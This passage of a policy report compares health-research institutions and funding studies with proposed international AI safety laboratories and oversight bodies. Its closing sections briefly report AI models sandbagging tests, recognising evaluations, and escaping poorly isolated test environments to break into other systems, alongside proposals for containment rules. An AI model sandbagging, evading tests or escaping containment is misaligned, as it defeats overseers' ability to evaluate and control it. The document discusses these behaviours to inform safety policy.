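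CEPI also attaches conditions to its grants so that poor countries can obtain and afford the resulting products. It softened the original conditions in 2018 after companies objected. An AI safety fund would face the same pressure from any developer whose cooperation it needed.

### What COVAX failed to deliver

In 2020 Gavi, CEPI and WHO set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich and poor countries would order through one pool, which would buy several vaccines in case some failed. The pool would distribute doses in proportion to population until every participant could vaccinate 20% of its people. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, which would serve as insurance in case the vaccines they had ordered separately failed.

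COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered a little over 900 million. Rich countries had already placed large orders directly with manufacturers, often before COVAX had the money to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one producer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged there in the spring of 2021, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports for months. Ghana received the first free COVAX doses in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

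The pool's richest participants could also buy elsewhere, so they had no reason to wait their turn. A programme to share computing time or access to models among countries could fail in the same way. Its members would need firm contracts before a crisis. They would probably also need suppliers in more than one country, because a government can block exports that a supplier has contracted to deliver.

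### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Influenza changes so fast that manufacturers have to update the vaccine regularly, and a WHO network has made this possible since 1952. National laboratories collect samples from patients and send a selection to a few specialist centres, which compare them and help WHO recommend vaccine strains twice a year. Companies receive the recommended viruses and make the vaccine.

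For decades countries sent flu virus samples without asking for much in return. Then Indonesia, which had many human cases of H5N1 bird flu, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Indonesia expected to be unable to afford such vaccines in a pandemic, and it stopped sending samples. In early 2007 its health minister publicly defended the decision as a matter of sovereignty and fairness. Other countries called it reckless, because scientists needed the samples to see whether the virus was evolving to spread between people. Both sides had a point, since the refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians, but Indonesia had no other leverage.

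After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of potentially pandemic influenza promptly. Manufacturers that receive them sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating a tenth of their vaccine output in a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's influenza surveillance network also pay $28 million a year, about half of its running costs. No influenza pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether companies and their home governments would hand over the doses on time, though the experience of COVAX gives reason to doubt it.

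Governments are now trying, with great difficulty, to extend this bargain to other diseases. WHO's assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025, but countries cannot begin to sign and ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They missed the first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

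A ninth round of talks ended in November 2026 with the annex still unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that May 2027 remains the target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more sessions in January, February and March. Basic definitions were also unsettled in the autumn, when the draft still left open whether to exclude influenza viruses, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for a group that campaigns for developing countries.

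Much of the trouble arises because a laboratory can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving a sample. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want to allow anonymous access to the sequences. Developing countries would then have no practical way to find out who had used their data and owed them something for it. A country can withhold a sample until it gets a contract, but it has little to bargain with once the sequence is in a public database.

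This is the health precedent closest to the problem of model access, because in both cases outsiders need something that one party controls, and that party wants to know what it will get in return. In exchange for access, a government or research body could offer developers intelligence about attackers, expert testing they cannot do themselves, or a presumption that they have met a legal duty. The dispute over sequences also suggests that the form of access matters. A developer can keep enforcing its conditions if named researchers examine the model on its own servers, but not if it hands over the weights.

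Frontier developers' bargaining position is very different from Indonesia's, though. Indonesia had little money but held samples that well-funded vaccine makers needed. Frontier developers have the models, most of the money and many of the best researchers, so an offer of benefits may not persuade them unless it is backed by a legal requirement.

### How far the health analogy holds

No company owns a virus, so any country with patients can study it. This is health researchers' clearest advantage over people who study frontier models. But companies own drugs and vaccines, and their secrecy has caused serious problems. Governments stockpiled the influenza drug Tamiflu before outsiders had seen the full reports of its trials. Independent reviewers began asking Roche, the manufacturer, for the reports in 2009 and did not get complete ones until 2013. Their review found that the drug shortened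 symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. RECOVERY avoided such difficulties with dexamethasone because the drug was old and anyone could make it.

Medicine deals with company ownership of data mostly through law. In most rich countries, a firm must give the regulator its trial data before it can sell a new drug. People who cite health partnerships as models for AI sometimes forget how much those partnerships depend on this rule.

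Health bodies are also better at coping with change than CERN or the IPCC needs to be. The influenza network revises its recommendations twice a year because the virus changes, and its laboratories stay open between revisions. A network that keeps AI tests up to date could work similarly, though its schedule would be faster and less regular because developers release models when they like.

The analogy is weakest on measurement. Clinical trials can use agreed endpoints such as death. Doctors often rely on substitutes that are quicker to observe, but they can check these against deaths later, and sometimes the substitute is badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, reasonably assuming this would save lives. In a large American trial in 1989, patients who took either of two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to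 die as those who took a placebo.

Alignment researchers have many proxy measures but no definitive outcome to check them against, as the RECOVERY trial had with death, so they cannot easily tell a safer model from one that recognises tests. They cannot wait for a disaster to provide that outcome, because the research is meant to prevent one. Safeguards against misuse are easier to assess, because testers can count how many attackers get past them. A shared protocol modelled on RECOVERY should therefore start with these safeguards rather than with alignment.

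Health research also produces dual-use results. In 2011 two teams showed how to alter H5N1 influenza so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Biologists have never fully agreed on who should make such decisions. Still, most medical findings are safe to publish, and a finished vaccine is of little use as a weapon. Ho and colleagues cite Gavi as a precedent for a body that would spread access to advanced AI, but they warn that such a body might spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. For safety research, they cite CERN and ITER as precedents instead.

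Countries hoarded vaccines during the pandemic, but they have less reason to hoard AI safety methods, unless a method also makes models more capable or exposes weaknesses in their own. Every dose that Britain gave to its own citizens was one that Ghana could not have, whereas a country can share a safety method and still use it. Governments do have strong reasons to hoard the chips and models that researchers need to develop these methods.

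## Statistical studies of research funding, team size and large projects

CERN, ITER and the Human Genome Project are single cases, so it is hard to tell how much of their success or failure came from their organisation. Economists and sociologists have tried to measure such effects across many scientists, papers and projects. Much of their data comes from biomedicine, and none of it comes from AI safety.

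### Long funding for people, short grants for projects

Most American biologists depend on grants from the NIH. Its standard grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and reviewers often want preliminary results before they approve a project. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them decide what to study. It appoints them for about five years and usually renews their appointments at least once. If it doesn't renew an appointment, it keeps funding the scientist for two more years.

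Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether these terms produce better science. A simple comparison can't answer that. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, and they would probably have outperformed their colleagues without its money. Ideally HHMI would have drawn names from a hat. A quasi-experiment tries to get close to a lottery using decisions that nobody randomised, and this one had three steps:

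1. The economists found people who had cleared a similar hurdle. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields but still needed other grants.
2. From each person's earlier record, including highly cited papers and NIH funding, they estimated the chance that HHMI would appoint someone like that. They gave more weight to prize winners with a high chance, and dropped 49 people who had no real counterpart in the other group.
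3. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments. If an HHMI scientist had always published two more papers a year than her counterpart, that difference cancels out.

On this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by about 97%. Appointees also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which is hard to explain if HHMI merely selected exceptional scientists. The gap between the groups appeared only four or five years after appointment.

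The method corrects only for differences between scientists that appear in the records or stay constant over time. If HHMI's judges could tell which scientists were about to branch out, some of the effect comes from their selection. HHMI's funding was also generous, and its scientists published no more per dollar than NIH grantees, so the benefit of freedom is hard to separate from the benefit of money. The research-policy blog Nintil suspects that the effect is too good to be true and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues are also unsure how far it would scale.

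The delay is a drawback for AI safety. If the same timing applied, a fund that adopted HHMI's terms in 2027 would see little benefit before 2031.

### The cost of changing subject

Unlike HHMI, which lets scientists choose their own subjects, a safety programme wants them to work on a subject it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH offered money for research on specified topics. He found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of funding.

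According to the abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change research direction by one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers considered a change of that size small in practice. The abstract of the published version omits the figure, so it is best treated as rough. Myers also found that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost.

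It would be a mistake to budget for AI safety using Myers's figure of $1 million each, which implies an extra $100 million a year to move 100 established scientists a short distance from their current subjects. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, animals and staff, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often keep the same tools. But the machine-learning researcher may be weighing a grant against a company salary rather than against another grant, as the biologist is. Myers's data also come from scientists who were already seeking NIH grants, so they cannot show what it costs to attract students, who have less to give up.

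In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers writes that he knows of no grant meant just to let a laboratory change its focus, because funders nearly always expect new results for their money. A safety fund could offer such grants for a year at a time and find out quite cheaply whether researchers take them and stay in safety research.

### Team size and disruptive work

Sociologists have drawn the best-known argument against large research efforts from citations. In 2019 Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used an index based on what later authors cite. If later authors cite a paper but ignore its references, the paper has displaced earlier work. If they cite both, it has developed earlier work. The index is

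D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, B the number that cite it along with at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. It runs from −1 for pure development to 1 for pure disruption. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, 70 of them without its references, and another 100 cite only its references. D is then (70 − 30) / 200, or 0.2.

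The 2017 preprint *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* reports that a solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Some of this difference is due to subject, since some fields, such as particle physics, need large teams. When Wu and his co-authors allowed for this by comparing the same scientists' work in larger and smaller teams and accounting for the content of the papers, nearly two thirds of the effect remained.

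Critics object that the index penalises long reference lists. Suppose the paper in the example had cited twenty more relevant papers. Ten of the 70 later papers would also cite one of the additions, and perhaps 200 more papers would cite the references but not the paper itself. D would fall to (60 − 40) / 400, or 0.05, though the discovery is the same. Large teams tend to list more references. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, allowed for this in 7.8 million articles and found that the effect of team size was tiny and turned positive from eight authors upwards.

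Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that their critics had counted only five years of citations, while work by small teams takes longer to gain citations. With the same statistical model and ten or more years of citations, small teams again scored higher on the index.

Huang and Xie (2026) raise a challenge that this reply does not answer. In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, they randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length. Large teams then scored higher, whether the scores used two years of citations or all of them. Huang and Xie also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. The mean score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more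 in a sample of 47 million publications. The new index also identifies prize-winning papers much more reliably than the old one.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within the month that the new index classes nearly all important work as disruptive. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself cannot produce a negative score, so many obscure references can outweigh the one work that the paper really builds on. Their example is a paper reporting a 1995 experiment that produced a Bose-Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had produced one in rubidium. The old index gives the paper −0.55 and the new one gives it +0.61. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

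This is a good objection to the new index, but it does not show that the original claim is correct. Lin, Yang and Wu also show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, large teams write more than their share of the most developmental 5%. That could be true even if large teams also write more than their share of the most disruptive papers. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists grow. Both 2026 papers are preprints, and funders would be unwise to rely on either.

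The dispute may have little bearing on AI safety. In their preprint, Wu and colleagues list computing and engineering among the few exceptions to the pattern they found. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. The number of authors on a paper also doesn't indicate the size of the institution that pays them, since a very large fund can support hundreds of three-person teams.

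### What temporary secrecy cost in genetics

Celera, the Human Genome Project's commercial rival, sequenced some genes first. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used these genes to measure how restricting data affects later research. Celera's rights over each gene lasted at most two years and ended once the public project resequenced it. Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20 to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the rights ended.

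The genes Celera sequenced first were not a random sample, so they may have been less interesting ones that scientists would have neglected anyway. Williams got similar results from several versions of the comparison, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The effect may also depend on the form of the restriction. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found no important effect of human gene patents on follow-on research, perhaps because a patent makes the information public, while Celera sold access to a database.

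A safety method that its inventors kept back for two years might miss several generations of AI models. That is a reason to publish methods by default, though not working attacks on a model's safeguards. The public project ended Celera's control by sequencing the same genes from other people's DNA, but AI lacks a similar remedy because outsiders cannot recreate a company's unreleased model.

### Overruns in very large projects

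Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies the management of large construction projects, reports in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) that nine in ten megaprojects worldwide cost more than planned. Overruns of up to 50% after inflation are common, and they did not improve over the 70 years for which comparable data exist. Benefits often fall short by similar amounts. ITER's delays are therefore not unusual.

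Flyvbjerg compares projects with their own forecasts, not with smaller projects that pursued the same goal. His figures therefore show that planners' estimates are poor, but not that ten small laboratories would have achieved more than one large one.

The cause is also disputed. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late* (2018), Flyvbjerg mostly blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, and thinks the particulars of a project hardly matter. Other specialists give more weight to changes of plan and technical problems. ITER offers some support for their view, since its steel sectors did not fit together, which an honest forecast would not have prevented.

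A computing centre for safety research can grow in stages, so it should be easier to keep within budget than a reactor. But computing projects can also overrun. The British health service's IT system went over budget by 400 to 700%, compared with 80% for the Channel Tunnel. A sponsor given an estimate of $1 billion for a new AI institute should at least ask what happens if it costs $1.5 billion.

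### Whether to concentrate or spread the money

Based on the 2019 team-size study, James Evans, one of the sociologists behind it, argues in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders should act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, most of which will fail. The theory of parallel research paths also supports backing many efforts when a field does not know which approach will work.

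A simple calculation helps show when he would be right. Suppose a fund has $50 million, and a team has a 2% chance of an important finding with $1 million and a 6% chance with $5 million. Fifty small grants then yield one important finding on average, while ten large ones yield 0.6. The small grants do better because a team's first $1 million adds 2 percentage points to its chance of success, while the next $4 million adds only 4. But if the work needs $4 million of computing before it can produce any result, the small grants yield nothing and the large ones still yield 0.6.

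Biomedical studies provide little evidence about that threshold. An HHMI scientist with a new idea could usually begin testing it in her own laboratory. A safety researcher with ten years of guaranteed salary has less use for her freedom, because she may be unable to test an idea about the newest models if she can't afford the computing or the developer won't let her examine the weights. Work on evaluation methods or small public models is closer to the biomedical case, and there the argument for many modest, long grants is fairly strong.

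Wu and colleagues found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Cautious reviewers may have chosen safe projects, or applicants may have proposed what they thought reviewers wanted. A safety fund that splits its budget into many small grants could still end up supporting very similar projects if the same committee reviews every application.

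A sponsor can combine a large central body with independent teams. Computing, secure premises and negotiations with developers all require a minimum scale, so one large body is better placed to handle them than fifty small ones. Choosing research questions does not require that scale, so the central body could leave it to many independent teams with long grants. No one has tested this combination in AI safety. A fund could begin to test it by holding a lottery among applicants of similar merit, which would remove the main weakness of the HHMI study. The fund would still have to define success, and citations would be a poor measure because papers from AI companies attract more of them than academic papers do.

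## Institutions proposed for AI safety research

No government or company has yet built a large international laboratory for AI safety, so the evidence about one comes mostly from plans. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. More detailed designs followed from 2023. They differ most on whether the institution should study other people's models or build its own.

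### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues set the terms for much of the later debate. Their eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as university researchers, and they sorted the possible international bodies into four models:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to agree on the risks and opportunities, much as the IPCC does for climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries to apply them and perhaps check that they did.
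- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and give access to countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would carry out technical safety research.

They also judged which functions each goal requires. For safe development and use, they answered "yes" to building expert consensus, setting standards and helping countries meet them, but only "maybe" to joint safety research.

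The AI Safety Project would have its own computing and engineers on the scale of CERN or ITER, and would study developers' models under agreements with them. Its researchers would work out how to build and release AI systems that are reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues hope its prestige and equipment would attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety. They would open membership beyond governments, because companies and charities have much of the expertise.

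The first members would probably be those already worried about the risks, such as the American and British governments, leading developers and civil society groups. Membership should widen later, so that developers around the world recognise the results and use them. The project would publish its safety findings for everyone. Members could jointly own its other inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries some reason to join instead of waiting for the free results.

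Ho and colleagues see two main problems, the first of which is access to models. A visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these would hurt the developer's business and could spread a dangerous system. They suggest restricting membership, dividing information so that few people see all of it, controlling how researchers access the models, and reviewing work internally. But a narrow membership makes it harder to win support from the rest of the world, and scientists who see only part of an experiment cannot check it properly.

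The second problem is that the project might draw safety researchers away from developers. Dual appointments would only partly solve this, since no company would readily let a rival's employee inspect its unreleased model. Ho and colleagues add that the problem may shrink if safety work becomes a profession separate from model development.

They expect progress on reliability and misuse to be a priority, but leave open whether an AI Safety Project would be the best way to achieve it. Chatham House is similarly cautious about a safety-only CERN, but notes that such a body could test models from several companies side by side, which no developer can easily do alone.

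### Larger, smaller and more exclusive designs

Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in May 2023. Under his proposal, the US government would compel the leading companies to cooperate on safety research and to train and test risky models in government data centres cut off from the internet. Outside scientists could study the internals of large models there. Unlike an international laboratory, a government can impose these requirements on companies in its territory. But naming the project after a secret weapons programme would give other countries reason to doubt that safety was its only purpose.

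*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed design for a European institution. The institution would study interpretability and reliability, scale up promising results into cutting-edge systems, develop applications and improve hardware. On one track, programme directors would fund outside teams, as in the ARPA model. On the other, in-house teams would do the work that needs tight security or close daily collaboration. A pure ARPA agency, by contrast, would have to send sensitive models to its contractors.

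Member states would keep final control through a board. Two independent expert boards would check whether the research fits the mission and whether the institution is scaling up and releasing its systems responsibly. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join later, but without access to the most sensitive technology. The proposed legal form is a Joint Undertaking, which EU governments can set up under existing treaties.

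According to the Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment*, the plan would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, a third of the seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Its annual spending would be roughly seven times CERN's. Governments and companies would provide most of the money, and the institution would earn some by licensing technology and renting out computing. An institution that depends on licence fees needs products that customers want, so its managers might cut safety research in a bad year to protect the commercial work.

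Miles Brundage was one of Ho's co-authors while he worked at OpenAI. His own later plan is much more ambitious. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a coalition of companies and countries that would start small and eventually lead the world in AI development. The order of work matters most to him:

1. The members design and build chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable thieves and saboteurs.
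2. They pool their safety research and agree on a plan for building systems far more intelligent than people.
3. They build those systems and distribute smaller versions around the world.

Brundage reasons that if the members combined their knowledge of how to build powerful models before securing it, someone would steal it. Companies might share a guarded site and its power supply while keeping separate chips. America's National Security Agency might regularly try to break in to test security, and researchers might each know only some of the project's methods, so one leaker could not give away everything. Brundage concedes that dividing knowledge too much could stop outsiders from trusting the project. He is not sure the plan is right, and he thinks the biggest obstacle is that nobody has shown in detail why companies and governments would join.

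Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits, while companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. By design, the proposal does not cover how states would agree on the ban or enforce it. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes one means of enforcement, in which an inspection agency would work alongside a single facility for training frontier models. Only countries that verifiably committed to safe practices could import large numbers of AI chips.

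Other plans that invoke CERN aim mainly to help countries catch up in AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" pool resources to build their own advanced AI. The plan is partly commercial. It cites Airbus, which sells aircraft, as a precedent alongside CERN, and argues that hospitals, manufacturers and other demanding customers will pay for AI they can rely on. This could support useful work on reliability, but probably less work on dangers that customers do not notice.

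A bottom-up alternative would link existing laboratories instead of founding a new one. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network, which also compares itself to CERN, connects researchers with existing supercomputers. A similar network for safety research could start with a few shared tests and add members as it proved useful, much as the ATLAS experiment grew out of groups that had already worked together. According to Chatham House, AI safety may need such distributed efforts more than particle physics does. However, a loose network has little to offer a developer in return for access to an unreleased model, and securing that model at every site would be difficult.

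The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes an institute with about fourteen resident scholars and a budget of $12 million a year, about a thousandth of the annual cost of the European blueprint. It compares the proposed institute to the RAND Corporation in the early Cold War, whose researchers helped develop concepts such as second-strike capability before governments could negotiate over nuclear weapons. The proposed institute would not need access to companies' models or training data. It would do no technical safety research, so it could complement a laboratory but not replace one.

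| | AI Safety Project | European blueprint | Brundage's coalition | MAGIC | Small institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety research | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Developing and distributing very advanced AI | Being the only developer of advanced AI | Concepts for governing AI |
| Money | Members' contributions | €30–35 billion over three years, public and private | Pooled by companies and countries | Member states | About $12 million a year |
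| Site | Left open | In-house teams and outside contractors | Secure data centres, possibly in several places | One international laboratory | One institute |
| Members | Governments, developers and civil society | European states and close partners at first | A small coalition that grows | States that sign the ban | None |
| Access to frontier models | Agreements with developers | Builds its own | Members build them together | Builds the only ones | Not needed |
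| Security | Restricted membership and divided information | In-house track and tiers of membership | Highest level, before any pooling of capabilities | High, with a ban on rivals | Little needed |

### RAND's business test

RAND found five concepts of a "CERN for AI", a useful warning to anyone who announces support for one, because the name covers very different institutions. Sastry and colleagues had already distinguished a general computing centre from one for socially useful applications and one for safety. Supporters of these three centres could sign the same petition but disagree about what to buy first.

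RAND proposes using Porter's five forces to compare the concepts, asking how much value each kind of institution could add and what coordination problems would stand in the way. The business scholar Michael Porter published the method in 1979 to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. An analyst examines the rivalry between existing firms, the threats of new entrants and substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers.

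The method is easy to apply to a safety-only laboratory. The laboratory's suppliers have strong bargaining power because a few developers control the models and a few firms make the chips. Its customers are the developers and governments that would apply its findings, and they can ignore those findings unless a law prevents it. Company safety teams and national institutes are partial substitutes. New entrants can start without a facility as large as a particle collider, and everyone competes for the same researchers. A laboratory that built its own models would no longer depend on other developers, but it would still need chips and would face far more rivalry. The fourteen scholars would depend little on suppliers.

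Porter designed the five forces method for firms that want to keep the value they create, whereas a safety laboratory is supposed to give most of its value away. If a company did the same research and published it, a commercial rival would be worse off but the public would not. The method is therefore better at showing where a laboratory would struggle for access, staff and influence than whether it would be worth having.

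### Studying models or building them

The founders' hardest choice is where to get models. A safety-only laboratory depends on companies for them. Chatham House expects developers to keep much of their data and engineering knowledge to themselves, and expects outsiders to learn late about problems that companies find internally. Public bodies also already struggle to compete on pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that people with new doctorates joining AI companies often earn twice the cap on most US government salaries, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A new institution could set its own pay scales, but its jobs could still be less attractive if researchers could not work on the newest systems.

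Developers could also capture a laboratory. If it needs a developer's permission for its next experiment, its director has a reason to soften the report on the last one. Chatham House suggests that CERN's system, in which many member states have equal votes, would protect an AI laboratory from pressure by one government. It would do less to protect the laboratory from a company that could stop supplying models.

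If the laboratory built its own models, its researchers could examine them at every stage of training and test the effects of changing the training data. Outsiders can seldom do this with a company's newest system. Brundage also argues that several companies at similar levels of capability now race each other, whereas a single project with a long lead could stop and solve a safety problem.

In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a new project's effect on the risk of disaster depends on how it changes the size of the lead. When the leader is 0.2 ahead of one bitter rival, the risk is 80%. If an equally hostile project enters 0.1 behind the leader, the leader must cut its safety level to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. A project that enters far behind both teams does not change the risk. If the strongest teams instead merge into a project that is 0.8 ahead of everyone else, it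 can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

A public laboratory that nearly catches up could therefore be the worst of the three outcomes, and many of the catch-up plans aim for roughly this. Hostility between teams also matters. If other teams trusted a public laboratory with the technology, they would fear it less than they would fear another company, and would have less reason to cut corners to beat it. But the model takes the leads as given, so it can't be used to work out how a small coalition would gain a lead of 0.8 without alarming the countries left out. China's government, for example, might respond to a merger of American companies by speeding up its own programme.

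Whether a new laboratory could reach the frontier is also in dispute. Petropoulos and colleagues pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just built a strong model with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer does not always win. But they also reported that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. Their proposed institution would have about €10–12 billion a year. That might still fund excellent safety research, but the case for building models depends on those models being close enough to the frontier to matter.

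Whoever ran the only laboratory with superhuman AI could have more influence than most governments, even if it had a public purpose. Brundage wants strong protection for whistleblowers, clear records of who can change a model's goals, and procedures for removing leaders. MAGIC would spread the benefits among its signatories. These rules are sensible, but an organisation with no rivals has fewer outsiders able to check that it follows them. A single project could also settle on one approach to safety and lose the advantage of exploring several in parallel.

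Defenders of concentration can fairly reply that power over AI is already concentrated, and that those who hold it are mostly accountable to shareholders. This comparison favours a public project if governments can control it, but less so if the project begins as an alliance between the companies and the intelligence agencies that guard them.

As a middle course, a laboratory could train models a generation or two behind the frontier, purely for research, and rely on legal rights of access to study the newest ones. Training its own models would let it run experiments on training without becoming another competitor at the frontier. It would still need access to the newest models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, but it would depend less on any one developer's goodwill. Of the proposed institutions, the AI Safety Project could adopt this approach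 most easily.

### Research or inspection first

Some campaigners think these laboratories would not address the main problem. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong essay by one of the drafters of a call for international "red lines" on AI, assumes that safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It argues that a CERN for AI would realistically be a new laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies and imposing a pause might help, according to the essay, but the companies' chiefs would never agree to it. The essay therefore recommends that governments first agree on binding limits and then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

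The essay cites the ozone agreements as a precedent for deciding first and working out the technical details later. That fits the record of the ozone panels, which benefited from controls already in force. But the Montreal Protocol limited named chemicals, which officials could measure in tonnes, and it is much harder to say what an AI inspector would measure.

More than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a call for red lines in September 2025 that asked governments to have enforceable limits operating by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the call did not define the limits and that American opposition made early action unlikely. An earlier statement, signed by many of the same people, proposed banning several kinds of behaviour, including "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a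 test. To enforce that ban, inspectors would need a reliable way to distinguish a model that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it, and finding such a method is a research problem.

Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* makes the general case for starting with research. He describes a cycle in which research on risks leads to recommendations, regulators act on them, and the remaining questions lead to new research. He thinks an international body is better placed to do this research than national or local ones, and draws lessons from CERN and the IPCC. The weakness of this argument is that a cycle can be entered at any point, and since each round of research leads to another, a government that waits for the research to be complete will never act.

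Some rules need little new science. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. A limit on the size of training runs can be enforced largely by counting chips and monitoring data centres, though inspectors would still need better tools for finding hidden ones. Such a limit would also stop harmless models. Research matters more for a rule that lets a developer proceed once it has shown that a particular model is safe.

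An open letter of 13 October 2026 calls for an international body to oversee advanced AI. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports around 400 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 from 34 countries. They wrote after AI models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. They want developers to keep models with advanced hacking skills "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks, by default. The international body would set the alignment and containment standards that must be met before a model can be connected. Developers would have to report containment failures to it, and the reports would eventually become public.

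The air gap is a blunt rule that a developer can adopt at once. It is also expensive, because many customers want AI agents that can work online. The rule would therefore give companies a strong interest in research on reconnecting agents safely. Regulation would also supply some of the data for this research through the register of failures, since outsiders now learn about most incidents only when a company chooses to disclose them.

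Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. That explanation is a reason to doubt that the incidents foreshadow a catastrophe, but an engineering standard for containment would be a natural response to such failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. However, the Act does not bind developers in their dealings with customers outside Europe, where an international body would add most.

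Industry leaders have also publicly supported such institutions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once called for a CERN-like body for safety research. In July 2026 he proposed a standards body that would develop benchmarks for AI risks with the US government's help, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Benchmarks come from research, so even a standards body would need laboratories to supply them.

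How much research distracts from regulation probably depends on its cost. A €30 billion laboratory would take up ministers' time and give governments a commercial stake in AI, which might later make them hesitate to regulate it. A small institute that developed tests for inspectors would do neither. The main risk with small research bodies is that politicians announce one and treat the problem as dealt with. Founders can reduce this risk by tying the research to a requirement that developers provide access.

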